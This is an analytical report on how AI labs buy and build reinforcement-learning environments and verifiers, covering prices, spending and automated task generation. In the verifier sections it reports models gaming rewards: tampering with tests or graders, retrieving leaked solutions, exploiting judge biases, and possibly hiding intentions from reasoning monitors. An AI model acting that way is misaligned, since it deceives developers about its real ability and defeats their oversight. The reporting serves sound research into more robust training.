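Most public prices come from Barber and Denain, whose sources broadly agreed on $200 to $2,000 per task. One founder of an environment company had mostly seen prices in that range and thought $20,000 was possible but rare. The highest prices were for especially complex software-engineering tasks.

Prices for environments vary more. Kourabi and Patel report about $20,000 for a copy of a website, such as one an agent might use to practise ordering food. A faithful copy of a complex workplace product such as the messaging application Slack costs around $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's sources. The blogger andersonbcdefg writes in *Don't build an RL environment startup* that labs regularly pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for copies of the project-management tool Linear and the sales software Salesforce.

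| What the lab buys | Reported price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| An especially complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely | Barber and Denain |
| A simple website copy | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| A detailed copy of a workplace product | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A copy of Linear or Salesforce | hundreds of thousands, sometimes millions | andersonbcdefg |
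| A supplier's contract for one quarter | often six or seven figures | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the ordinary price | Barber and Denain |

A lab can spread the price of an environment over the tasks that use it. If a $300,000 copy of a workplace product supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. A $20,000 website copy with the same number of tasks adds about $67. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, which at $20,000 each would cost several million dollars, very little for a company of its size.

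Website copies also last, so a lab buys one once and reuses it for later models. It can also feed records of earlier attempts back into other stages of training. Tasks stop being useful sooner, as models master them, so a lab may have to keep paying for new tasks in environments it already owns.

The premium for exclusive rights probably reflects lost sales. A supplier that could sell the same environment to four or five labs will want about four or five times the price to sell it to only one.

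Prices may not reflect what environments cost to produce. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling them in January 2026, most of them small and backed by investors. Anthropic was often a new company's first customer. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wants many competing suppliers so that prices fall, and that investors' money helps pay for the work in the meantime. Competition should lower prices fastest for simple website copies, because many firms can build them.

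### Did the forecast come true?

Mechanize forecast a few thousand dollars per task for around August 2026. The top of Barber and Denain's price range, from early that year, was close to the forecast, but most of the range was well below it.

Suppliers rarely publish what they charge per task, and the public prices from the second half of 2026 are for raw material used to make tasks, such as internal emails, meeting recordings and histories of code changes. Financial News' *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, describes a growing trade in this material. After the start-up Wormly agreed to join the software company HubSpot, it received four offers of up to $300,000 for its code and employee communications, and its chief executive turned them all down. Protege, a broker of such data, handled $30 million of transactions in 2025 and at least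 $100 million in 2026. Demand for realistic work data clearly rose, but we can't infer the price of a finished task with a verifier from the price of raw emails.

The forecast was probably right for some tasks but wrong for the average one. At $2,000 each, a pool the size of Reflection's would cost nearly $2 billion, so large pools must contain many tasks that cost far less. For example, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to train its V3.2 model. Buying those tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost $5 million to $49 million.

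Greenblatt thought at the time that Mechanize's figure was perhaps ten times too high for the average environment, but found it more plausible that labs would pay that much for some very good ones. Prices from early 2026 are consistent with this, though they leave out what labs generated themselves rather than bought from suppliers.

### Total spending on environments and on compute

Anthropic is the company with available figures for both environment and compute spending, though the environment figure is only a plan. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion on environments over the next year. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent nearly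 $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. An environment budget of $1 billion would be about 5% of the nearly $19 billion spent on compute in those nine months. The periods don't match exactly, and Anthropic may have spent more or less on environments than it was considering.

This understates the cost of environments relative to training compute, because the $19 billion apparently includes compute for serving customers. If half of the $19 billion went to training and research, environments would cost about a tenth as much as that compute. The ratio would be higher still for reinforcement-learning compute alone.

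The share also depends heavily on the date. Anthropic spent $2.334 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, or about $4.7 billion a year, so the $1 billion it discussed spending on environments was more than a fifth of its recent annual spending on compute. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and $1 billion was only about 2.5% of that. To keep the original share, Anthropic would have had to raise its spending on environments to over $8 billion.

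OpenAI's president testified in May 2026 that the company expected to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, according to Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026). An earlier projection put OpenAI's compute for research and development at about $19 billion for the year, roughly double the 2025 figure. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic does, but they don't say how much, so outsiders can't work out the same ratio for OpenAI.

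Suppliers' revenues give a rough idea of the size of the whole market. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade training material, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays these figures from The Information and adds that 91% of the revenue came from developers of AI models. By June Mercor was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year. Kourabi and Patel put the revenue of Surge, another large supplier, at close to $1 billion a year in January. Environments account for an unknown part of these sums, which also pay for other training data and for evaluating finished models. The same is true of the $500 million a year that the six largest Chinese labs reportedly spend with American data firms (EconoTimes, *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese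 AI Lab Training*, 2026).

Mechanize predicted that spending on data and on compute would grow together. Mercor's revenue grew by 70% while Anthropic's compute bill nearly quadrupled, which suggests that data spending has grown more slowly. But this compares only one supplier with one customer, and labs are also doing more of the work themselves. OpenAI has been building its own team to produce human data, partly to avoid paying suppliers' margins. The salaries of such teams don't appear in suppliers' revenues. When a lab uses its own models to write and test tasks, much of the cost presumably counts as compute.

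A task can cost more than the compute for a training run on it, even though labs spend much less in total on environments than on compute. Both can be true because labs use most of their compute for other things, such as serving customers, pretraining and experiments, and because they pay the prices in the table for only some of their tasks.

### Why low spending does not mean environments are plentiful

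Environments could be scarce and valuable even though labs spend no more than a twentieth as much on them as on compute, because a lab can spend only as much as its suppliers can usefully deliver. A founder of one supplier told Barber and Denain that the company's revenue was limited by how fast it could produce more tasks of the required quality.

Experts are not especially hard to find. Mercor says it has more than five million in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Mercor's finances also suggest that recruiting is not the scarce service, since a company that controlled access to something very scarce could probably keep more of its revenue. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, and its gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 27% the year before.

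Managing the experts is harder. Someone has to motivate contractors, make sure they aren't asking a language model to write the task, and confirm that someone has actually verified the result. If a model fails every attempt, a second expert may have to solve the task without seeing the answer, to show that it can be solved. Suppliers also revise each task and its verifier many times to prevent reward hacking. This work needs people who know both the profession and what current models can and can't do.

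Much of what suppliers sell fails these checks. A researcher at one lab told Barber and Denain that many website copies are buggy programs written quickly with an AI model and are useless for training. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, seanzcai criticises established data companies for valuing volume over quality. Seanzcai writes for people in this business, and rivals have an interest in disparaging each other's work, but Barber and Denain heard much the same complaint from buyers.

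Using more suppliers creates more management work for the lab. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, has built a platform to manage them, and requires most of them to use particular technical frameworks. Problems at a supplier can also interrupt its work for a lab. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed by July.

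By Greenblatt's figures, a billion dollars would buy 10 million environments at $100, one million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. Greenblatt counts $100 as about an hour of a decent software engineer's time, so one million environments at $1,000 would take 10 million hours, or about 5,000 people working full-time for a year. Hiring on this scale is possible, since Mercor alone paid its contractors around $400 million in the first half of 2026. But a lab also needs to check which environments are sound, and every additional task adds to that work.

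More compute is easier to buy than more environments, because chipmakers and data-centre companies already have an industrial process for supplying it. Greenblatt expected labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on compute for reinforcement learning, mainly because they can't usefully increase spending on environments as quickly. If he is right, spending on environments is low partly because they are in short supply.

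Large premiums for exclusive rights and six-figure offers for a small company's messages may reflect scarcity, or they may only show that a few very rich companies are bidding for something that costs them little. To tell whether environments limit a lab, one would need to know how much its models would gain from another $100 million of environments compared with another $100 million of compute, and labs don't publish that comparison.

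Better methods for making environments may matter more than larger budgets. Greenblatt suggests that they could account for most of the gain in environment quality. They save money because a lab gets more good tasks for the same price and wastes less compute on bad ones. But Greenblatt also expects these improvements to carry over less well to models several years later than other training advances do, so a lab would have to keep updating its methods.

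## Why are reliable verifiers hard to build?

A verifier almost always measures something easier to check than what the lab wants. For example, it may check whether software passes tests or whether a report meets a list of criteria. Training rewards whatever passes, so the model may learn to produce more of the bad work that the verifier misses. Verification is close to perfect for formal proofs, but for much office work labs depend on model judges, which make many more mistakes. A trailing lab needs a judge that keeps up with the model it is training, though that judge doesn't seem to have to be the strongest model.

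*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, attributes the difficulty to conflicting requirements. A verifier has to be practical to run on huge numbers of attempts, reflect what the user wanted, and stay accurate as the model learns to exploit it. Unit tests are easy to run at that scale and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Model judges cover more of it but are easier to fool. Human experts are good at judging what users want and are hard to fool, but they can't grade millions of attempts.

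### Why small error rates matter most on hard tasks

A verifier can pass a failed attempt (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Suppose a verifier passes every correct attempt and wrongly passes 2% of the failed ones. The effect depends on how often the model really succeeds:

| True success rate | Correct attempts passed, per 10,000 | Failed attempts passed, per 10,000 | Share of passes that are correct |
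|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| 2% | 200 | 196 | 51% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 85% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 140 | 96% |
| 70% | 7,000 | 60 | 99% |

When a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts, only about half of the rewarded attempts are correct, compared with about 96% when it succeeds on 30%. The verifier is equally accurate in both cases, but a harder task produces more failures that it can wrongly reward and far fewer correct attempts, so mistakes make up a larger share of the rewards.

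With this verifier, even an impossible task would have a 2% pass rate from false positives, about the minimum that Barber and Denain's sources wanted.

False negatives can also be more common on hard tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes a verifier without access to reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If the verifier in the table also rejected 49% of correct attempts, only about a third of the attempts it passed would be correct at a 2% success rate.

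### Random errors and errors the model can learn

A model can still learn when half of the rewarded attempts are wrong, provided the errors are random. In the 2% example, a correct attempt always earns the reward, but a failed one earns it only one time in 50. Under GRPO, correct attempts get an advantage of about +4.9 and failed ones an average of about −0.1, so training still favours correct work.

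*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a general rule based on the difference between two rates:

J = share of correct attempts that pass − share of failed attempts that pass

If J is positive, errors mostly slow learning, and a lab can make up for them with more compute. If J is zero or negative, more compute doesn't help and may make the model worse. In the example, J is 0.98.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested how much random verifier error training can tolerate on coding tasks. The model's average test score peaked at 0.892 with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives, and at 0.869 with 30% of each. With 50% of each, when the verdict is no better than a coin toss, the score still peaked at 0.781, so most of it didn't come from the verifier. Relative to that baseline, raising both error rates from 5% to 30% reduced the gain by about a fifth, which is surprisingly little.

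Errors that share a pattern are much more dangerous. Suppose all the false positives in the example came from one shortcut, which the model used in about 2% of its attempts. Every use of the shortcut would then get the same advantage of +4.9 as a correct solution, and the shortcut might be easier to repeat. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found in training experiments that progress often levelled off when the verifier rewarded an easily learned pattern that didn't interfere with real performance, and that training could collapse when the pattern conflicted with it.

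More compute can make up for a noisy verifier, but if the verifier is exploitable, extra compute mainly gives the model more chances to find the flaw.

### Proof checkers and answer keys

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from formal rules, so a wrong proof practically never passes. But if the problem is translated badly into formal language, the checker can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. This translation is the main difficulty in using a proof checker, and most tasks outside mathematics and software have no formal statement.

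Answer keys are cheaper and work for any question with a short, definite answer. A program compares the model's final answer with the stored one. The stored answer may be wrong, or the program may reject a correct answer written in a different form. A lab can reduce both kinds of error by having several people or models solve each problem independently.

A verifier that only compares final answers with an answer key can't detect when a model has reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs and often accept proofs with obvious flaws. An answer key is no use when the task is to prove a theorem in ordinary language, because the proof itself is the answer.

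### Unit tests

Tests can score any program whose behaviour another program can observe. They are unreliable when they require something the task didn't specify, or when they don't check something that matters. One of Barber and Denain's sources pointed out that many solutions may pass the same tests even though some are much better engineered than others.

The best-documented audit is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI selected the benchmark's 500 bug-fixing problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three experts independently reviewed each candidate. The new audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

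The review found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One set of tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features the description didn't mention. One of these problems came from a code change that fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

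OpenAI audited only the problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. But hard problems matter most in training, and these had already passed one expert review.

Faulty tests can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a detail that the task description left out, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered this detail from the project's release notes.

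Human review this thorough is too slow for training. Having six engineers review each of 138 problems takes at least 828 reviews, and doing the same for Reflection's nearly one million tasks would take about six million. The Qwen team instead had an AI agent explore each coding environment and decide whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Measured against human annotators, the version of the agent that was best at checking tests had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 91 for judging clarity but only 81 for judging whether the tests matched. Bad tasks were much more common among those that a model never solved. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two other coding benchmarks but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

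Training attempts can also expose faults. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined the many additional passing solutions that training produced and found 74 tasks with flawed tests that an earlier check had approved. A lab with more compute can run more attempts and find more of these faults, but someone still has to look for them and repair the tests.

### Solutions the model finds instead of writing

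Even good tests can't distinguish a solution the model wrote from one it found. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with MiMo-V2.6 had leaks in the project's recorded history. It links to a post on the subject by the evaluation company Vals AI, but doesn't say how many environments were sampled or how often models used the leaks. CMLKevin and Sun are also seeking support for a team that would do such audits. Xiaomi's technical report describes removing later history, but if the figure is right, the removal either missed a lot or didn't cover everything Xiaomi released.

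CMLKevin and Sun say that Chinese labs assign too few people to finding such faults. From conversations with employees, they report that project leaders prefer to have senior researchers work on capabilities and think that looking for faults would slow development too much. This weakness would persist even if the labs had more chips.

After closing the obvious leaks, the Qwen team measured how often its model's training attempts passed. About 60% passed overall. Only 41% to 47% passed when the model tampered with the tests or the grading program, though this may partly be because models try such things when they are stuck. When the model retrieved existing solutions, 72% passed. Retrieval occurred in only about 4% of attempts, but it was the behaviour most strongly associated with success, so training would tend to reinforce it.

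The Qwen team then added a monitor that reviews the whole attempt as well as the final code. Together with the filter for bad tasks, this reduced the share of problems solved by reward hacking from 28.57% to 0.56% across three coding benchmarks. The share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The combined share fell from about 69% to 61%, so a lab that looked only at the total score would have preferred the worse model.

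Leading labs also struggle to build reliable verifiers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a study by the coding company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommends in place of SWE-bench Verified. An auditing model judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models do this more often, but the models' methods have become more sophisticated. Models often look for another route when developers block one.

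Barber and Denain's sources saw resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment. Rogero warns that if a lab bases part of the reward on a monitor of the model's written reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating. A separate monitor that doesn't affect the reward avoids this, but then someone has to act on what it finds.

### Checking what changed in an application

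For office tasks, a program can inspect the application after the model has finished. If the task was to enter several invoices in an expense system, the program can look up the records and compare the amounts and dates with those on the invoices. Such checks work for any task that leaves a definite record, regardless of the steps the model took.

A verification program checks only what its author thought of. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (Huang and Wang, 2026), an account of the Chinese data industry, gives the example of an email that the system marks as sent, though the model may have sent it to the wrong person or left out the attachment. A check that looks for one new record would also miss damage the model did to other records.

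Developers can add conditions for each of these mistakes at little cost. But some requirements don't appear in the application's records. If a manager asks for help arranging a meeting in Shanghai, the bookings may all be valid even though the trip is inconvenient for everyone. For such tasks, suppliers hire people who know the work to write a rubric. Huang and Wang report that some tasks need 40 or 50 criteria, and a few need more than 100, which raises the price.

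### Rubrics graded by a model

Rubrics can score work that has no single right answer, such as medical advice, but writing them takes expert time. OpenAI brought in over 260 physicians for its health benchmark, according to Patel and AJ's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The judging model can also make mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and length among the things that can bias its scores.

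In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors develop during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers but did not affect training. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

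With the weak judge, the share of the model's newly earned credit that the panel considered undeserved rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On a separate health benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

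Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required point, or discussed a related topic. The weak judge made these mistakes about seven times as often.

The rubrics themselves were also flawed, and a better judge did not fix them. The panel preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical prompts when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it graded the same answers without one. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

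Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics put too much weight on including content and too little on avoiding errors. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and less than 9% to criteria that penalise mistakes or unwanted material. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the weights. It is much harder to list all the ways an answer can mislead than to list the facts a good answer should contain.

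*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that training scores and independently measured quality diverged, and proposes changing the rubric reward during training so that the model can't settle on one template. Labs can also give the judge more to check. The Qwen team's judge for web pages operates the finished page in a browser, which makes it less biased toward long code than a judge that only reads the source. Rubrics with expected values, like many of those in *GDP.xlsx*, should also make errors less likely, because the judge can do part of its work by comparing against an answer key.

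### Learned reward models

A learned reward model is a neural network that learns from examples, such as people's choices between two answers, to score new answers. It can score almost anything, including tone and style, without a written list of criteria, but its mistakes are harder to find without one. OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. According to Rogero, several of OpenAI's models then kept mentioning goblins.

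Flattery is a more serious example. Anthropic thinks models tell users what they want to hear partly because they exploit biases in reward models, and Patel and AJ attribute GPT-4o's flattery partly to training on users' preferences. Feedback from users can still be valuable. Training on signals from real users, including their comments and behaviour, raised the Qwen team's score on a private coding benchmark by 13.3 percentage points.

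Reward models could also save time in coding, where running the tests can delay training. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) warns that reward models that score unfinished attempts can lose accuracy when the coding model or its tools change. A lab therefore has to keep collecting new ratings as its model improves, at least some of them from people.

### Does a good judge need a strong model?

If only the best models could judge well, a lab that trails in compute would also trail in verifiers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with their panel, using 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts:

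| Judge | Agreement with the panel, medical | Agreement with the panel, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% |

The two open-weight GPT-OSS models came within about two percentage points of GPT-5, though the smaller has only 20 billion parameters. The Qwen model is larger than that one but did far worse, mostly because it marked criteria as met when the panel had judged them unmet. The choice of judge therefore mattered a great deal, but size did not determine how well a judge did. Any lab that trails in compute can download the GPT-OSS models, but the larger one costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which is one reason labs still use weak judges.

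The answers in this test came from a 7-billion-parameter model, whose mistakes are probably easier to spot than those of a frontier model. *Checking the Checkers* describes a verifier that recognised 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. A judge's reliability seems to depend on how strong it is relative to the model it grades, so a judge that is good enough today may fail as training improves that model. This helps followers while their own models are behind, because stronger judges are already available to them. A leader has no stronger outside model to use, though its own best model can serve as the judge.

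DeepSeek, which trails the leading labs in compute, has shown that a lab can also improve its verifier without access to a stronger one. Shao and colleagues wanted to grade proofs written in ordinary language, which can't be checked against an answer key. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict the mathematicians' score.

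This left a loophole, because the verifier could predict the right score for a bad proof while reporting faults that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real, and made its assessment part of the verifier's reward. The average quality of the fault reports, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

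The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs and also had to grade them. About three-quarters of the model's reward depended on the proof and the rest on the accuracy of its grade, so it got a higher reward if it reported a fault it couldn't fix.

As the proofs got better, their faults became harder to find. Shao and colleagues therefore ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the second model to check every fault it reported. If enough reports of a fault held up, the proof received a low score. If none did, it received full marks. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely, and spot checks showed that its scores agreed well with experts' judgement.

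DeepSeek's finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human scored 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on DeepSeek's verifier.

The method makes verification depend on compute. For the hardest competition problems, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 checks per problem before any revision. A lab with ten times the compute could run many more such checks, in training as well as in use.

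When a verifier reports a fault in a mathematical proof, another model can usually confirm it by reading the proof, which is easier than finding the fault. An alleged mistake in a sales report may depend on what a customer agreed to on the telephone, which a model can't check by rereading the report.

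## Can AI models build the environments themselves?

Models already build many of the tasks and environments that other models train on. For coding tasks, building them this way can cost less than a thousandth of what suppliers charge. The approach works best where a program can check the result, as with bug fixes or planning under fixed constraints. But the automatic methods still start from things people made, such as old bug reports and office files, and some broken tasks pass their checks. Thorough checking also takes a lot of compute, so automation replaces part of the task shortage with a need for more processors.

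### Mining real code changes

Programmers have fixed a huge number of bugs in public, and many of the fixes came with tests. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) turned such fixes into training tasks automatically. It began with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), each linked to a report of the problem. They came from over 30,000 repositories that were written mostly in Python and had licences that allow reuse.

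They first kept only changes that the project had accepted, that touched no more than 15 files, and that added or altered tests as well as other code. Without tests there would be no verifier. They also dropped changes linked to several reports, presumably because the tests might then check more than any single report mentions.

To get the old software running again, the researchers then had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, read each project's setup files and write up to three installation recipes. If a recipe failed, the model read the error messages and revised it. In 31% of the repositories, this produced a working recipe for at least one task. An agent that tried out commands inside the container sometimes did better, but it needed far more compute, so the researchers used the first method.

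Finally, the pipeline ran the new tests on the code with and without the fix and kept only tasks that met the same fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass conditions as Xiaomi's.

| Stage | What it removes | Candidates left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests linked to a report | | about 450,000 | 100% |
| Simple rules | changes without tests, unaccepted changes, very large changes | about 153,400 | 34% |
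| Installation and test runs | software that won't install, tests that can't tell broken code from fixed code | 21,336 | 4.7% |

It therefore took about 21 pull requests to get one valid task. "Valid" only means that the tests pass with the original fix and fail without it. The tests may still reject other correct solutions, as OpenAI found some tests in SWE-bench Verified do. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on human ratings to spot such faults, but its accuracy was only 67% on whether the tests were correct and 79% on whether the description was clear. Giving every description the more common rating would have matched the 79%. The researchers used the model's ratings to label tasks, not to remove them, so the yield of good tasks is lower than 4.7%.

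### Planting bugs in working code

Mining can't produce more tasks than programmers have left behind. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) avoids this limit by creating tasks from working software that it deliberately breaks. An agent gets up to 100 steps to install a project and run its tests. A person then spends about seven minutes checking the installation and keeps the project if more than 80% of its tests pass. One installation can support hundreds of tasks.

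The researchers made bugs in five ways. They asked a language model to add a bug to a function. They also asked it to rewrite a function from its description, which often introduced bugs by accident. A program made mechanical edits, such as deleting a condition or changing an operator. A model undid past changes to the project. A program also combined several of these bugs into one harder task.

The pipeline then ran the project's tests on each broken version and kept the bug only if at least one test that used to pass now failed. Those tests became the verifier, and the original code was a known solution. A language model wrote a bug report from the broken code, one failing test and the test output. The number of candidates and the cost per valid task below are calculated from the yields and prices Yang and colleagues report.

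| How the bug arises | Candidates | Valid tasks | Yield | Model cost per valid task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model adds a bug | 31,900 | 17,887 | 56% | 0.7 cents |
| A model rewrites a function | 11,900 | 4,173 | 35% | 11 cents |
| A model undoes a real change | 6,900 | 2,344 | 34% | 16 cents |
| A program edits the code | 38,900 | 15,641 | 40% | practically nothing |
| A program combines bugs | 10,400 | 10,092 | 97% | practically nothing |
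| All | 100,000 | 50,137 | 50% | 2 cents |

Most failed candidates either changed code that no test covered or turned out not to be bugs.

The dataset cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time, but the money covered bug reports for only 10,000 of the tasks. Writing reports for all of them at 2.54 cents each would bring the cost to about 5 cents per task. At $100 an hour, the researcher's time adds another 4 cents per task. The cheapest tasks that Barber and Denain heard about cost $200 each.

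The cheap tasks were not equally useful. For each kind of task, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful attempts by a stronger model. It solved 9.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on undone changes, 8.8% after rewritten functions and 8.6% after mechanical edits, differences that are within the margins of error. Training on bugs that a model had added on purpose, the largest group in the dataset, gave only 5.7%.

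The dataset is also much less varied than the mined one, with 128 repositories compared with 3,468 in SWE-rebench. This matters because He and colleagues found that a new repository helps training much more than another variation on an old one.

*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) argues that real tasks are inherently more effective than larger numbers of synthetic ones. It reports that training on tasks built from real repositories raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 22% to 64% on SWE-bench Verified. In a controlled comparison, SWE-smith's synthetic tasks gave slightly worse results than SWE-Gym, a set of real tasks about a twentieth the size. Yang and colleagues had found the opposite. Their model, trained on 500 successful attempts at SWE-smith tasks, scored about 8 points higher than SWE-Gym's, but they used a published score for SWE-Gym instead of training both models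 themselves. Real tasks are probably somewhat better one for one, but planted bugs cost only a few cents each, so they don't have to be as good to be worth using.

### How DeepSeek generated environments for tool use

Mining code changes and planting bugs both require an existing program with tests. To train a model on tasks such as planning a trip or running a shop, somebody first has to create the application, fill it with data and write a verifier. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used an agent to do this work.

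The agent starts with a type of task, such as planning a trip, and a container that has a command line and a search tool. It collects or makes up data for the task, such as hotels with prices and ratings, and stores it in a database. It then writes tools for using the data, for example a function that lists the hotels in a city.

Next, the agent proposes an easy task and writes one program that solves it and another that checks the answer. The solving program may call the tools but may not read the database directly, so a working solution shows that a model with the same tools could solve the task. If the checking program rejects the solution, the agent corrects one program or the other until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder in steps, updating both programs each time and adding tools if the existing ones aren't enough.

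One finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The limits for the second day depend on the price of the hotel. If it costs 800 yuan or more, the two meals must cost less than 350 yuan together, both restaurants need at least four stars, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions takes a long search, but a program can easily check a proposed plan.

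DeepSeek chose tasks with this property, so the method suits scheduling and booking better than writing a persuasive report. The same agent writes the task and both programs, so if it misreads the task the same way in both, the programs will agree on a wrong answer.

As a last filter, DeepSeek had its model attempt the tasks in training and kept those it solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. These were 5% of the roughly 85,000 tasks DeepSeek describes, because most of its training used real settings. The largest group, 50,275 search tasks, used the real web. For these, agents wrote questions about obscure subjects, other agents tried to answer them, and DeepSeek kept a question only if the stored answer was verified as correct and all the attempted answers were wrong.

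DeepSeek tested whether the synthetic tasks were hard enough by giving 50 of them to several models. The model that had generated them, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, solved 12% on the first try. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 34%, Gemini 3 Pro 51% and GPT-5 62%. A model can therefore write tasks that it rarely solves and that even a much stronger model often fails. This is possible because the agent builds each task from a solution it already has, whereas a model attempting the task has to find one.

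*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a second experiment, in which reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone substantially improved results on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments had not appeared in training. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was trained only on search and coding, showed no such improvement. DeepSeek published these gains only as a graph, and V3.2-Exp may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks. It still suggests that a few thousand tasks of a new kind can improve tool use when a larger number of search and coding tasks doesn't.

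### What Xiaomi added in 2026

One month later, Xiaomi described a much larger pool in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). The table compares it with DeepSeek's.

| Kind of task | Environment | DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and data analysis, with prompts from people | real | 30,575 | 90,000 |
| Coding, with generated prompts | real | none listed | 30,000 |
| Search, with generated prompts | real | 50,275 | 150,000 |
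| General tool use, with generated prompts | synthetic | 4,417 | 50,000 |
| Share of tasks in synthetic environments | | 5% | 16% |

For general tool use, Xiaomi's pipeline first maps which tools depend on one another. A tool may need another tool's output, or a step may work only after an earlier step has changed something the model can't see. The pipeline then builds an application and tasks around that map, so a model has to pass data between tools and keep track of hidden changes.

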